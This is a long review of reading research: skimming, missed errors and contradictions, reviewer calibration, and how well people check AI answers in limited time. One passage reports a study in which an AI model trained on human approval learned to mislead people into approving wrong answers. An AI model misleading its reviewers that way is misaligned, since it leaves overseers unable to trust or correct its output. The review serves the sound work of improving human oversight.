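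The length of the texts may explain part of the disagreement. The Wikipedia passages had only 118 to 162 words, so a skimmer had no sections to skip and had to choose between neighbouring sentences. Duggan and Payne's readers had 11 pages with headings. Guessing which sections are less important is probably easier than judging a sentence before reading it.

### When skimmers move on

Duggan and Payne explain skimming as satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A skimmer starts a passage and roughly tracks how fast she is learning from it. When that rate falls below a level she finds acceptable, she jumps to the start of the next passage. If she has little time, she sets the level higher and leaves sooner. She does not need to compare passages or know in advance which ones are important.

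Suppose the manager reaches a section on prices. She learns from the first two sentences that three suppliers gave quotes and that the new one was the cheapest. The third sentence repeats the point, so she moves on to the next section. If the fourth sentence says that the cheapest quote excludes delivery charges, she never sees it.

The students' behaviour mostly fits this explanation. In the first experiment, they opened about nine of the 11 pages when skimming and rarely went back to one. Leaving those returns aside, 31 of the 32 students went through the pages in order. Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that they spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, and more on paragraphs near the top of a page. They also spent longer on early pages than late ones. However, students reading half an article at normal speed did the same, so some of this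 difference probably comes from running out of time.

Wilkinson, Reader and Payne found that satisficing was also the most common method among learners dividing limited time among several online texts on a subject. Learners spent more of their time on the easier texts when time was short, and shifted towards harder ones when their learning goals were more demanding. If reviewers behave the same way, a tight deadline may lead them to focus on the parts of a report that are easiest to read, unless they have a clear reason to study the difficult ones.

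A more recent explanation is that skimmers plan ahead. Bai and colleagues found that people skipped 39 percent of the words when they had 30 seconds to read a text and 31 percent when they had 90. They also built a computer model of a reader that weighs the expected gain in understanding from each eye movement against the time it takes. Under the tightest limit, the model, like the human readers, prioritized getting through the text over understanding each part well. When Bai and colleagues weakened the model's ability to plan ahead across sentences, it read only the beginning of the text.

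The published version, *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, revises the preprint's free-recall scores from 44 to 64 percent with 30 seconds and from 52 to 73 percent with 90 seconds. The multiple-choice scores are unchanged.

Satisficing and the planning model both describe a reader trying to understand a text, and neither includes a step for checking whether the text is true. A false sentence can seem as informative as a true one, so a skimmer following either strategy has no particular reason to slow down when she reaches it.

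Reading the start of each passage and then moving on also works best when the important material comes first. Duggan and Payne note that writers often put it there, and Jayes and colleagues describe the "inverted pyramid" of news writing, in which the least important details come last. Professional writers and editors produced the *Scientific American* articles. None of these experiments used AI reports, so we don't know whether skimming works equally well on them. A report with a good summary may suit a skimmer, but an agent transcript records events in order, and the action that matters may be near the end.

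The preference for beginnings may also depend on the layout and the deadline. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, had people skim single pages of 146 words with no time limit. Skimmers spread their time quite evenly down the page, though this analysis left out the first and last lines. On a text this short, a reader can save time by going faster throughout, with little need to leave any part unread.

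### Words that skimmers see but do not fully read

A skimmer may also miss information in the parts she does look at. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* (Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues, 2020) studied this by measuring how long people looked at each word. In normal reading, people look longer at rare words than at common ones because rare words take more effort to recognise. If this difference disappears when people skim, they are probably processing the words less fully.

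In the first of two experiments, 32 students read 20 edited Wikipedia pages normally and then skimmed 20 more. They spent an average of 31 seconds on a page when reading and 16 seconds when skimming. For a page of about 140 words, that is roughly 270 words per minute when reading and 530 when skimming.

When reading normally, the students looked longer at rare words than at common ones, whether or not the words were links. When skimming, they did so only for links, looking at rare ones for 221 milliseconds and common ones for 201. For words that were not links, the times were 205 and 204 milliseconds. Skimmers also skipped about two thirds of the unlinked words the researchers tracked, compared with about half of the linked ones. They seem to have treated the blue links as signs of important information.

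Skimming halved the reading time, and the students still answered 86 percent of the questions correctly, against 91 percent after normal reading. This difference may understate what they missed, because the questions were simple and had only two possible answers. If students guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 72 percent of the answers after skimming and 82 percent after normal reading. They always skimmed second, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

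In the second experiment, a different group of 32 people could click the links and choose which page to visit next. They fully processed only the linked words, even when told to read for comprehension. They scored much lower than the first group, at 66 percent when reading and 60 percent when skimming. The pages and questions were also different, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from navigation. Reviewers who read a report on screen and decide as they go which sources to open may read less thoroughly than they intend.

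Links are also an uncertain guide to what a reviewer should read. They often mark the main concepts in an encyclopaedia, but in a deep research report they usually lead to sources, and a sentence with no source may need more attention than one with three.

Most of the time saved by skimming may come from rereading less. Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025), in *Reading and skimming clinical information*, tracked the eyes of fourth-year medical students at the University of Leicester. In their first experiment, 28 students read short descriptions of patients at an average of 202 wpm and skimmed others at 471 wpm. For each description in a clear font, skimming cut the time spent looking at words for the first time from 5.5 to 4.3 seconds and rereading time from 12.4 to 3 seconds, so rereading accounted for almost nine tenths of the saving. These readers had relevant training and the texts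 were close to their work, so the result may apply better to specialist reviewers than results from students reading encyclopaedia pages do.

In Soltan and colleagues' second experiment, 28 students read single sentences about a patient's symptoms, with or without being told the diagnosis beforehand. They spent less time rereading when they knew the diagnosis, whether they were reading carefully or skimming. A heading that states the conclusion might help a reviewer in the same way. But a wrong diagnosis could also make a poor explanation of the symptoms easier to accept, and Soltan and colleagues did not test wrong diagnoses.

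### Looking for errors

Instructions can change what a reader gets from a text even when she has plenty of time. Strukelj and Niehorster asked 60 Swedish speakers to read two texts normally, read two thoroughly, skim two, and check two for spelling errors. The participants answered five comprehension questions after each text.

Compared with normal reading, people spent about 43 percent less time on a text when skimming and scored about 0.7 points lower out of five. When reading thoroughly, they spent about 32 percent more time and scored about 0.3 points higher. Much of their extra rereading was of earlier parts of the page, and less was within the line they were on.

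Checking the spelling took about 29 percent longer than normal reading, but people understood about as little as when they skimmed. They looked closely at the words without putting much effort into the meaning of the text. A reviewer who checks formatting or reference style may therefore spend a long time on every page and still know little about the report's argument. It would be safer to do those checks separately from reading for content.

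The texts contained no spelling errors because Strukelj and Niehorster wanted everyone to read identical pages. The experiment therefore shows how much comprehension people lose when they look for spelling errors, but not how many they would find.

The third experiment by Soltan and colleagues did put false statements in the text. Twenty medical students read 56 sentences about clinical topics, some accurate and some not. For example, an accurate sentence about type 2 diabetes listed damage to the eyes, nerves and kidneys as possible effects, while the inaccurate version listed "panda eyes", which is bruising around the eyes. The students knew enough medicine to recognise many of the errors without looking anything up.

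When reading carefully, students spent an average of 1.7 seconds rereading an accurate sentence and 2.1 seconds rereading an inaccurate one. When skimming, they spent 0.45 and 0.53 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Soltan and colleagues conclude that skimmers connected the sentences less thoroughly with what they already knew. But inaccurate sentences still added about 16 percent to rereading time in skimming, compared with about 24 percent in careful reading. With only 20 students, the experiment could have missed a small effect in skimming.

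Rereading time is also only indirect evidence that someone has noticed an error. The students were told to read or skim for meaning, and none of the questions depended on whether a sentence was correct. A skimmer might have noticed that "panda eyes" was wrong and carried on, while a careful reader might have reread the sentence, found it puzzling and accepted it anyway.

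## Experiments on noticing errors while reading

Readers get credit on a comprehension test for accepting what a text says, including its mistakes. Psychologists measure how many mistakes people notice by planting false or contradictory statements in a text and seeing whether readers object. People miss many of these errors, even when the text is a single sentence and they know the correct fact.

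### Errors that readers know enough to catch

Most people see nothing wrong with "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" They reply "two", although they know Noah built the Ark. Erickson and Mattson reported this in *From Words to Meaning* (1981), and psychologists now call it the Moses illusion. It is an example of a semantic illusion, in which a reader overlooks a wrong word because it is close in meaning to the right one.

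*Moses and the Ark*, Büttner's 2002 doctoral thesis at Oxford Brookes University, collected the results of 20 years of these experiments. Erickson and Mattson's first experiment had only four misleading questions, each shown on a screen for five seconds. People overlooked the wrong word 52 percent of the time. The Moses question has 12 words, so someone who took the full five seconds would read it at 144 wpm, well below the normal pace. People missed 27 percent of the errors when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements to judge as true or false, and 36 percent when the questions were printed in a booklet.

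A later article, *The Moses illusion*, describes the best-supported explanation. People first roughly compare the sentence with what they know, and look more closely only if the two don't seem to match. Moses passes the first check because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water. If Nixon replaces Moses in the question, the illusion disappears. By the same logic, the manager is more likely to miss an error in her report that swaps the names of two similar suppliers than one that names a company in a different industry.

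Reminding people of the facts does little to help them notice errors. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit (1991), which Büttner summarises, people who studied the relevant facts before seeing the questions answered much faster and more accurately overall. But they still missed 31 percent of the wrong words, compared with 35 percent for people who had not studied. Readers can know the right fact and still miss the error if nothing prompts them to compare that fact with the sentence.

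Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked whether people also miss errors in subjects they know very well. They tested graduate students in biology and history on questions from both fields. The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but still missed some. A procurement specialist would probably do better than the manager on a supplier report, though she could still miss an error even when she knows the correct fact.

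The position of an error in a sentence also affects whether readers notice it. Brédart and Modolo (1988) gave French speakers statements that emphasised one element with the words "It was". People missed 9 percent of the errors when the wrong word was emphasised, as in "It was Moses who took two of each animal", and 34 percent when the emphasis fell elsewhere. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs. In one type of sentence, people found 80 percent of the errors in main clauses but 69 percent in subordinate clauses. Report writers often put background facts in subordinate clauses, as in "because the present supplier delivered late in four months, we recommend a change", where the reader's attention goes to the recommendation.

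Making text harder to read can help people notice errors. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people caught the Moses error more often when the question appeared in a hard-to-read font, but they also gave fewer correct answers to a question with nothing wrong in it. They seem to have become less willing to trust the first answer that came to mind, even when it was right.

### Burying the survivors

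Barton and Sanford (1993) had people read a short passage about an air crash and then say where the survivors should be buried. According to Büttner's summary, 40 percent failed to notice that survivors should not be buried. When the question asked about the "injured", "wounded" or "maimed" instead, 82.5 percent missed the problem. These words also describe living people, but less directly than "survivors" does.

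In a second experiment, Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the "surviving dead". The phrase contradicts itself, but 77 percent didn't notice. The word "dead" fits a question about burial so well that people seem to have stopped checking the rest.

A third experiment hid the question in a questionnaire about social issues and changed the type of accident. Between 26 and 46 percent of people noticed the problem in the four versions with a plane crash, compared with 73 to 93 percent in the matching versions with a bicycle crash. People expect deaths in a plane crash, so burials seem natural, but they don't expect them in a bicycle crash, so the question sounds odd enough for them to look at it again.

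Errors that fit the situation may therefore be the hardest for a reviewer to notice. If the manager already believes the current supplier is unreliable, a false claim about late deliveries will seem as natural to her as burials after a plane crash.

### Contradictions between sentences

Readers can find errors without outside knowledge when a text contradicts itself. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, tested this with 94 psychology students. They told the students that the texts could contain contradictions and that finding them was part of the task. They also worked through a practice text with the students and pointed out two examples. The students read at their own pace and could go back as often as they liked.

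One text was about politics and the media. Its second-to-last sentence described "frequent fluctuations in candidate preference" among voters, but the last sentence explained "this stability in the opinions of the electorate". To get credit, students had to write down the numbers of the two sentences and explain the conflict.

Glenberg and colleagues varied the length of the text and the wording of its last sentence. Some students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, which was about 65 words long in the politics text. Others read two introductory paragraphs first, which brought the total to about 200 words. In one version, the last sentence treated the false information as something the reader already knew, as in "this stability". In the other, it presented the information as a new conclusion, ending with "thus stabilizing political opinions".

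After each text, students rated how well they had understood it on a scale from 1 to 4. The table shows how many missed the contradiction and how many of those gave a rating of 3 or 4.

| Text | Wording of the false information | Missed it | Missed it and felt they had understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Already known | 5 of 47 (11%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New | 15 of 47 (32%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
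| Three paragraphs | Already known | 17 of 47 (36%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 of 47 (62%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |

The two conflicting sentences were always next to each other at the end of the text. Even so, adding about 135 words of introduction doubled the number of misses for one wording and more than tripled it for the other. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers try to attach each new sentence to something earlier in the text. A longer text gives them more places to attach it, including some that don't reveal the conflict. Wording has a similar effect. When readers see "this stability", they look back for the stability that the text has mentioned, but they can add a new conclusion to what they have read without matching it to anything earlier.

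With the longer texts, about half the students were confidently wrong about one of their two contradictions but not the other. This is close to what chance would produce if every student had the same probability of missing a contradiction, so the results can't be explained by a few careless students. If some had read carefully and others had not bothered, most would have caught both contradictions or neither.

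Students also reported contradictions in texts that had none, at a rate of 17 percent for one-paragraph texts and 30 percent for three-paragraph texts. A reviewer who looks hard for errors may therefore spend part of her time on correct sentences.

These texts were far shorter than a report. Glenberg and colleagues also describe two unpublished experiments with a 1,600-word text about how people perceive the size of objects. A sentence near the end contradicted something readers could infer from earlier parts. The readers had not been told to look for contradictions. In the second experiment, nobody noticed the conflict, and 95 percent said they were confident they had understood the passage containing it. The manager's two savings figures, on pages 3 and 30, contradict each other more openly, but they are also much further apart.

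### Explaining a contradiction away

Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people short paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later asked them to recall what they had read. Many had not noticed the contradiction. Their recall helps explain why, since these readers often remembered only one of the two statements, neither, or both with an explanation that made them fit together.

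Otero and Kintsch reproduced these results with a computer model of reading. In the model, the reader first brings up many possible meanings and connections, then settles on an interpretation that fits most of them and drops the rest. This usually helps, because it lets people ignore irrelevant meanings of a word. But a reader who gives too much weight to her first interpretation, or to what she already believed, may drop a statement that conflicts with it.

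Otero (1995), in *Estrategias básicas de aprendizaje frente a contenidos y métodos en la enseñanza*, an article on physics teaching, gives an example of a reader misunderstanding an ordinary text. Spanish pupils in their last year of school read a passage that defined superconductivity as the disappearance of resistance to electric current. One pupil later wrote that superconductivity occurs on surfaces without friction. She also recalled that it was difficult to use in industry, but left out the final sentence, which said that many new materials had immediate technical uses. Otero suggests that she may have connected "resistance" with friction and interpreted the rest of the passage to fit, without realising that she had misunderstood.

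People may also fail to use information they have understood and remembered. In one experiment in *Text validation*, readers judged whether sentences were consistent with the preceding text and overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In the next experiment, the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, and people did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. This suggests that the first group had the information they needed to spot the inconsistencies but did not use it.

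For the manager, "Is this report consistent?" may therefore be a much weaker question than "What saving does the report give on page 3?", which identifies the fact to retrieve. However, she can only ask the specific question if she already knows which facts to compare.

### Implausible words at higher speeds

All of these people missed errors at ordinary speeds or without time pressure. In the third experiment of her dissertation, Schwalm tested faster reading. Her 41 participants, all native German speakers, first read 22 short passages at their own pace, which averaged 245 wpm. They then read 22 more at each of three speeds, following a moving line as in her earlier experiments: their normal speed, 25 percent faster and 50 percent faster.

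Most passages contained a noun that was either plausible or implausible given an event in the previous sentence. Readers normally spend longer on an implausible word and go back to it more often. Schwalm used this extra time as a sign of comprehension monitoring.

People spent the most extra time on implausible words when they read freely. The extra time dropped most when the moving line was introduced, even though the line moved at each reader's normal speed. At 150 percent of that speed, people still spent some extra time on the implausible words, but less than in free reading. Losing control over the pace, or having to follow the line, may therefore have mattered more than speed.

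Everyone started with the slowest line and finished with the fastest, so practice could have hidden some of the negative effect of reading faster. Schwalm thinks people needed time to adapt to the line, because their reactions to implausible words became somewhat stronger again after the first paced condition.

General comprehension fell from 73 percent in free reading to 71, 70 and 66 percent at the three paced speeds. These differences were not statistically significant, but Schwalm asked only four questions at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

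As with the medical students who skimmed clinical sentences, the shorter time could mean that readers missed the problem or that they noticed it and carried on. Schwalm leans towards the second explanation because comprehension scores held up. But she deliberately wrote questions that did not concern the implausible words, so a reader could have missed all of those words and still answered every question correctly.

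Eye movements also don't show how many errors a person would report. In *Shallow semantic processing of text*, Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007) had people read sentences such as one in which Amanda was "bouncing all over" because she had taken too many "tranquillizing sedatives". Readers often failed to report anything odd, although their eye movements showed some disruption at the phrase. They had apparently registered a problem at some level without reporting it. Similarly, the manager could pause over a wrong figure for a fifth of a second and still approve the report.

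Another result suggests that comprehension and monitoring may depend on different abilities. Schwalm measured people's working memory capacity, which is how much information they can hold and process at once. Those with more capacity scored better on the comprehension questions but did not react more strongly to the implausible words. If this holds more widely, an organisation that chooses the staff who understand reports best might not get the ones who notice the most errors.

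### Counting errors when people hurry

Few experiments vary reading speed and count the errors that people catch. The closest in Büttner's collection is a 1997 study by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, in which Dutch speakers decided whether questions were accurately phrased. They missed 18 percent of the semantic illusions when the instructions stressed accuracy, and 33 percent when the instructions gave speed and accuracy equal weight.

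This suggests that hurrying can nearly double the number of errors people miss. Participants still missed almost one in five when they knew what kind of error to look for and were trying to be accurate. But the researchers changed the instructions and did not set a reading speed, so we can't use the result to work out how many more errors a person misses at 360 wpm than at 240. The items were also single questions. In a long report, a hurried reader may skip whole sentences and miss more errors as a result.

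Doing something else at the same time has a similar effect. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) asked some people only to watch for distorted questions, and others to watch for them while answering the questions. The first group responded correctly 62 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. Büttner cautions that response bias may explain some of this gap. Bohan (2008), in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, also found that detection depended on mental load and the instructions. The manager may be taking notes and thinking about her decision as she reads, and both could make her miss some errors.

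People do not always notice more errors when they read more slowly, though. In one of Reder and Kusbit's experiments, people revealed each question one word at a time at their own pace, and they spent longer on the words of questions they later got wrong. The time a reviewer spends on a page is therefore a poor guide to what she noticed there. The result does not show that slow reading causes errors, because people may have slowed down on questions that were harder for them.

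Schwalm found that comprehension stayed flat up to 360 wpm, but that doesn't make 360 wpm a safe speed for review. Error detection might hold up equally well, or it might start to fall at a much lower speed. An experiment could settle this by planting errors in a text as long as a real report and having people read it at several controlled speeds, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Expert reviewers with time to spare

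Two trials at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, tested how many planted errors peer reviewers report. Unlike students in a laboratory, who have little reason to care whether a text is right, peer reviewers know the subject, expect to find problems and can reread a paper as often as they like.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the names of the paper's authors nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a clear difference to this number.

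*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. After the first paper, one group had face-to-face training, another worked through a self-teaching package and a third had no training.

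Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29 percent) in the first paper, 2.71 (30 percent) in the second and 3.0 (33 percent) in the third. These averages include all three groups, and training made only a slight difference. Short courses of this kind do not seem to be enough to get experts to catch most major errors.

The error reviewers reported most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can undermine the results of a whole trial. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not recommend rejection.

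These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed. A reviewer who has found two fatal problems may see no need to list seven more, and some may have noticed a weakness but thought it too small to mention. Finding a flaw in a trial's method, unlike spotting a wrong name in a sentence, also requires a reviewer to think about how the trial should have worked, and sometimes to notice that information is missing. Many errors in AI reports are like this, such as a comparison of suppliers that leaves out delivery charges. The experiments suggest that expertise and ample time are not enough to find most such errors.

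### How well readers judge their own understanding

A reviewer who knew when she had missed something could go back and reread. Knowing this depends on what psychologists call calibration, which is how closely people's confidence in their knowledge matches the knowledge they can demonstrate. Researchers measure it by comparing people's confidence judgements with their test results (*Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text on a complex topic*, 2025).

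When students in Glenberg and colleagues' study rated their understanding at 3 or 4, they had missed the contradiction 32 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when they rated it at 1 or 2. Students were therefore more likely to have noticed the contradiction when they felt sure they had understood the text, but they still missed it in about one case in three.

Glenberg and colleagues' explanation is that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting a technical term they don't know, rather than continually checking. This saves effort and usually works, but a missed contradiction produces no such signal, so the reader's confidence doesn't drop. The researchers suspect that the problem is worst in unfamiliar subjects, where people are least able to tell what they don't know.

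The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) reports growing evidence that the feeling of understanding is an inference, which can be wrong, though people tend to treat it as a direct reading of how much they know. A page with an unnoticed error may therefore feel the same to a reader as an error-free page.

In a 1999 analysis funded by NASA, the psychologist Danielle McNamara tested PhotoReading, a commercial speed-reading method whose promoters claimed that people could learn to read at 25,000 wpm. She gave one expert in the method three chapters of a physiology textbook and then an exam from a course that used the book. The expert spent a total of 73 minutes on the chapters, a rate of 361 wpm.

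Before the exam, she rated her understanding at 4.5 out of 5 and expected to remember about 68 percent of the material. She then got four of the six true-or-false questions right, and eight of the 23 multiple-choice questions that depended on the text. Guessing would have produced about three correct answers on the true-or-false questions and six on the multiple-choice questions. She did not attempt the questions that required written answers, and she failed the exam.

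This is only one reader, and someone who believes strongly in a reading method may be unusually confident in the results. After the exam, this reader lowered her rating of her own understanding from 4.5 to 2. A manager who approves a report usually takes no such exam, and may learn of an error only when the decision goes wrong.

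## Experiments in which people check AI answers in limited time

A manager who reads an AI report is judging conclusions she did not work out herself. Researchers study this by giving people an answer, sometimes with an explanation or a source, and asking whether it is right. People can misjudge the answer because they run out of time, but also because they don't know the subject, have no evidence to check it against, or see little reason to make the effort.

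### A reading test designed to defeat skimming

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) measured how well people answer questions about a long text when they have almost no time to read it. They built the test for AI models, most of which could then take in only a few hundred words at once. The passages are stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. The average passage, about 3,900 words, would take 16 minutes to read at 238 wpm.

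The question writers read each passage in full and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about it. They earned a bonus for questions that careful readers could answer and most hurried readers could not. Hurried readers studied the question and options for as long as they liked, then saw the passage for 40 seconds. They could skim it or search for words, and had five more seconds to answer after it disappeared. At 238 words per minute, a person can read about 160 words in 40 seconds, or 4 percent of an average passage.

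The hurried readers answered 48.2 percent of the questions correctly. Guessing would score 25 percent, so they probably knew the answer to about three in ten. Other readers read the whole passage before answering, with no time limit. Three of them answered each question in a sample of 367, and the majority answer was right 93.5 percent of the time. Using the majority answer hides some individual mistakes, but even individually, these readers agreed with the accepted answers 91.2 percent of the time.

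Five readers answered each question under a time limit, and Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most of the five got it wrong. Half of the 6,737 questions met this definition. With no time limit, the majority answer was right for 89.1 percent of the hard questions and 97 percent of the others. The hard questions were therefore somewhat harder even without time pressure, but most of their difficulty came from the time limit.

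Time was clearly the main limit here. Pang and colleagues recruited one pool of 45 people for both tasks, paid them bonuses for correct answers in both, and gave them passages that contained the answers. With practice, hurried readers still raised their score from 39.5 percent in the first round to 58.4 percent in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. A reviewer with a specific question may improve in the same way, but the manager has no list of questions to start from.

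QuALITY is no longer a difficult test for AI. The best model in the 2021 paper scored 55.4 percent overall and 46.7 percent on the hard subset. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 87.6 percent overall and 76.2 percent on the hard subset. Its list is incomplete, so the best current models probably do better. Some newer tests are hard for people. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, wrote questions that require combining information from several documents. Individual people with the same documents typically got 40 to 60 percent right on their first attempt.

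### What length does to trust

QuALITY tests comprehension, not verification. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge whether an AI model's answer was correct, partly to find out whether a longer explanation makes people more confident in the answer.

In the main experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Some answers came with only a statement of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" (median nine words). Others had a short explanation (median 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (median 64 to 115 words). Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

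Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with only a statement, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Participants averaged 0.57 with only the statement and 0.54 with the long explanation, a difference small enough to be chance.

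These low scores came mostly from a lack of knowledge, as many of the questions were on university and professional subjects. Reading speed can't explain them, because even a 115-word explanation takes only about half a minute to read at 238 wpm. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the same answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers.

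The participants also had little access to evidence, and they were not allowed to look anything up for the trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues think people fell back on simple cues such as length. They mention a similar result, that readers find longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even if the extra text adds no information.

People trusted answers less when the model wrote that it was not sure. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the model's stated confidence matched the probability it had assigned to its answer. In those cases, people were better at telling which answers were right, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. A reviewer could therefore use accurate statements of uncertainty to decide which claims to check, but would still need evidence or knowledge to check them.

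It is uncertain how far the result about length extends to reports. The explanations were at most a paragraph or two long, and Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether the effect holds for longer answers to open-ended questions. Readers might think a 12,000-word report is more thorough than a 6,000-word one, or they might find the extra length annoying.

A smaller experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 700 questions in each condition. The participants might have done better if they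 had known more about GPT-4, but the explanations may also have contained little information about what it would do next.

Neither experiment separates the effect of fluent writing from those of length and content. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which could reward writing that merely seems right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that after a model was trained on human approval, people with three to ten minutes to check an answer approved wrong answers more often.

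### An explanation or the sources

A reviewer who doesn't know whether a claim is true can look for evidence or ask an AI model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared these two kinds of help in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They gave each of 80 people 20 claims to judge, half of them true, with no time limit. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One true claim was "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons".

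Participants who saw only the claims judged 59 percent of them correctly. A second group also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked most relevant, and got 73 percent right. A third group saw a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote from the same paragraphs, and got 74 percent right. People with the explanation averaged 1.01 minutes per claim, while those with the paragraphs averaged 2.53 minutes.

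The explanation saved 60 percent of the time without reducing accuracy. But ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims, so someone who accepted it every time without reading the explanation would have done slightly better than the people who read it. The table shows how accuracy depended on whether the verdict was right. It includes two more groups, one that saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim and one that saw both the paragraphs and the ordinary explanation.

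| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who saw its explanation accepted the verdict about two thirds of the time and did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so the wrong explanations do not seem to have made them hesitate. In their comments, many said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Those who rejected a wrong verdict had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself, a clue that is missing when a wrong explanation is consistent.

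Showing people arguments on both sides, a simple form of debate, reduced this problem but made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Adding the explanation to the paragraphs did not clearly help either. People took slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone (2.7 minutes per claim), and their accuracy on claims that ChatGPT got wrong was 43 percent instead of 54 percent. With only 16 people in each group, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

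The ten paragraphs for each claim contained about 1,880 words in total, which would take eight minutes to read at 238 wpm. People spent two and a half minutes per claim, so they must have skimmed or looked for the keywords that the website highlighted. For almost a fifth of the claims, the paragraphs also lacked some of the evidence needed to judge them, so reading more carefully would not have helped. ChatGPT was wrong more often on these claims, which helps explain why people with the paragraphs did little better than guessing when it was wrong.

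A more recent experiment, with about twice as many people, supports the main result. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged AI answers, of which 70 percent were correct. One group had the full source document, another had its most relevant passages, and a third had an explanation written by an AI model. The three groups had similar overall accuracy and were about equally confident.

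On the incorrect answers, however, the group with the AI explanation did far worse than the other two. The average person with the full document would have done better than about 88 percent of the people with the explanation, and the average person with the selected passages would have done better than about 96 percent. These percentages are approximate because they assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve.

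All three groups judged the same answers, so this difference came from what they had to check them against. This is encouraging for a reviewer with little time, because people with selected passages did not do worse than those with the whole document. If the manager's report came with the relevant lines from the delivery records, she could check the claim in seconds. A paragraph assuring her that the records support the claim would be quicker to read than the full records, but it could be wrong in the same way as the report. Selected passages are risky too, because whoever selects them could leave out the line that shows the claim is false.

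### When people decide how long to spend

People do not always use the time they have. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged whether pieces of content were true and whether an AI had written them. Half of the judgements took 34 seconds or less, and 83 percent took less than a minute. Participants were right about truth in 67.3 percent of the faster judgements and 74.1 percent of the slower ones, and about authorship in 47.8 percent and 56.4 percent.

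Slower judgements might be more accurate because people use the time to think, because careful people are both slower and more accurate, or because some items held people's attention and were easier to judge. The paper presents the comparison as exploratory. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to assign people different amounts of time. Si and colleagues found almost no relationship between time and accuracy across all their groups, but in the group that had only ChatGPT's explanation, longer times went with lower accuracy. This may be because people can spend a long time rereading an explanation without learning anything new.

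Motivation is easier to test, because researchers can pay people more for correct answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people checked facts with various kinds of AI help. A bonus made them spend longer on each task, by about the same amount for every kind of help, so they had evidently been working faster than they needed to. A manager who faces no consequences for a wrong approval may also work too fast, and giving her an hour instead of half an hour might then change very little.

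Every kind of AI help in those experiments also made checking slower. The increase in time was largest when people saw only search results, possibly because they read them carefully. People also took much longer when the assistant showed its evidence, perhaps because they opened the linked pages. Some of the extra time may be well spent if people use it to read sources.

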